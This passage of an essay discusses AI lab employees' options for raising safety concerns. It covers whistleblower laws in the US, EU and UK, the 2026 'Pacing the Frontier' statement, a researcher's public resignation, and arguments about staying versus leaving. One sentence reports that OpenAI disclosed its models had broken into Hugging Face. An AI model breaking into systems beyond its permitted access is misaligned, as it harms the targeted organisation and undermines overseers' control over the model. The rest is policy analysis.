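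The law leaves out most of the harms usually discussed in this debate, such as fraud, ordinary surveillance and sexual images made without consent. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so it offers very little to a Google employee who objects to a classified contract.

When SB 53 took effect, the United States had no equivalent federal law. Anthropic's staff gained some federal protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026, but only for reporting matters such as fraud. An employee could report Anthropic for falsely telling investors that it had completed a safety test, but if the company honestly disclosed a danger in its prospectus, there would be no fraud to report, however serious the danger. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting people who report a company's failure to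 respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no other law.

European law protects more kinds of people, and sometimes allows them to go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But they must have reason to suspect a violation, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems made exclusively for military purposes. British law, which covers DeepMind's staff in London, protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. It doesn't protect them if the disclosure is itself a crime, as revealing official secrets might be.

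All these laws protect the person who gives a warning, mainly from retaliation by her employer. They don't require anyone to take her advice.

### Pacing the Frontier

AI employees probably took a much smaller risk in the summer of 2026, when staff of rival companies acted together. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that soon had more than 1,200 signatures. It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Its only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such research.

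The signers did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It is therefore hard to call this a staff protest. In April, Google's staff had asked their employer to give up a particular contract, whereas these signers asked a government to prepare for something their employers said they wanted too.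 Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may dislike publicity, but others may have doubted that the endorsement would protect them.

A safe statement can still be useful. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it would help establish "common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. Laboratories usually excuse racing by saying that their rivals would never agree to slow down. That excuse is weaker once the rivals' chief scientists have publicly asked for the means to do so. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing those means without waiting for the government.

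The companies' pauses in the summer of 2026 were responses to their own accidents, so the signers can't take credit for them. The statement also didn't commit its most powerful signers to much. At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay on pacing, proposing legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. But he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) criticises that passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Both positions fit the statement, which probably explains why so many people signed it.

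### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on the early stages of training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build systems that could improve themselves. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI.

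The headline of that article calls Coxon a whistleblower, but he did not reveal a hidden violation. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it do so later. The whistleblower laws would have been little use to him, because a general prediction about an industry is hardly a specific danger or a violation.

Coxon mainly gave the public an insider's opinion. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His estimate is a personal judgement, but his agreement about the danger made Coxon more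 credible, because Hubinger still worked at the company and had reason to defend it.

Coxon acknowledged that his departure alone would not slow the race, as Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports. He also asked other researchers not to put their heads down and tell themselves that it was happening anyway, according to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. These views are consistent because a hundred researchers who demand better conditions together are not replaceable, even though one researcher may be.

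Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within two days. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared later that week, but Amodei had already signed the July statement, so Coxon may not have influenced it. The announcement does not seem to have deterred investors. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Coxon joined the protesters outside its headquarters and said only political action would slow the companies down. Earlier that month he had called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but said he liked money, and people mocked him for it. He then promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Giving the money away makes his motives easier to trust, but it doesn't make his argument about racing any better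 or worse.

### Whether careful people should stay

Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Someone who wants careful people to help build dangerous systems will worry that resignations leave a laboratory to the careless. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses the complaints that might have improved it.

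Suppose 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would object if their managers skipped a safety test, and the managers give way when at least 15 object. If ten of the 20 resign, and the laboratory replaces them from a pool in which one applicant in five would object, it ends up with 12 objectors, too few to stop the managers from skipping the test. If the resignations also discourage careful people from applying, the number of objectors may fall to ten.

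But this assumes that the objectors would have spoken up. Hirschman also discussed the officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and stayed in President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues gave them the role of official doubters, listened politely and carried on. A safety researcher may likewise become the person whose objections everyone expects and discounts, and her presence may even make the laboratory look more careful than it is.

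Hirschman's account suggests that resignation is better used as a threat. The 20 researchers may never have to leave if they agree beforehand to resign together should the managers skip the test. The threat works only if the managers believe it, and they are more likely to believe it if other people have actually left. A public resignation can therefore strengthen objectors at another laboratory, even if it weakens those who remain at the first. A resignation helps less if the person leaves silently, which confidentiality agreements encourage. Norbert Wiener and Joseph Rotblat both refused military work after their own wartime research, but Wiener published his refusal at once, while Rotblat had to conceal his reasons.

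The case for staying also depends on the job. A tester who has persuaded her managers to delay two releases loses that influence if she leaves. A researcher who makes training faster has much less influence to lose, and her work contributes to the problem she is worried about for as long as she stays.

### Who gets to decide

Critics of staff protests object that nobody elected the engineers. If a government may lawfully use AI for defence and a company's board has agreed to supply it, they argue, a few hundred employees should not be able to overrule both. This is a serious objection, even for people who sympathise with Google's protesters, because a right to block projects would also extend to employees whose reasons they reject. Engineers might, for example, refuse to build protections against election fraud because they disliked the party that asked for them.

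However, refusing to do something is different from preventing others from doing it. An engineer who secretly weakened a targeting system would be overriding an elected government. If she openly declined to build it, the government could find somebody else, and democracies have often let people refuse to fight even in wartime. The US government named eight companies in its classified agreements of May 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026), so a refusal by Google would not have left it without AI. This helps to answer the democratic objection, but it also means the protest would have achieved little for the people the signers wanted to protect. If the staff of all eight companies refused together, they would have much more influence and would owe the public a much better justification for using it.

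The objection about boards is weaker when the company has changed its terms. Liguori joined DeepMind while Google still promised not to build AI for weapons. The board was entitled to change the policy, but she had not agreed to the new one. An employee who took a job partly because of a promise has a fair complaint when her employer withdraws it. She can ask for different work or leave, though she can't expect the board to run the company as she would.

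Voters also need to know roughly what a government is doing before they can approve it. Military secrecy is often justified, and legislators can inspect some of what the public can't. But if a contract forbids the supplier to veto uses of its model, and the network prevents the supplier from seeing those uses, its employees can't tell whether the contract's limits have any effect. They aren't overriding anyone by asking for an independent inspector who can check.
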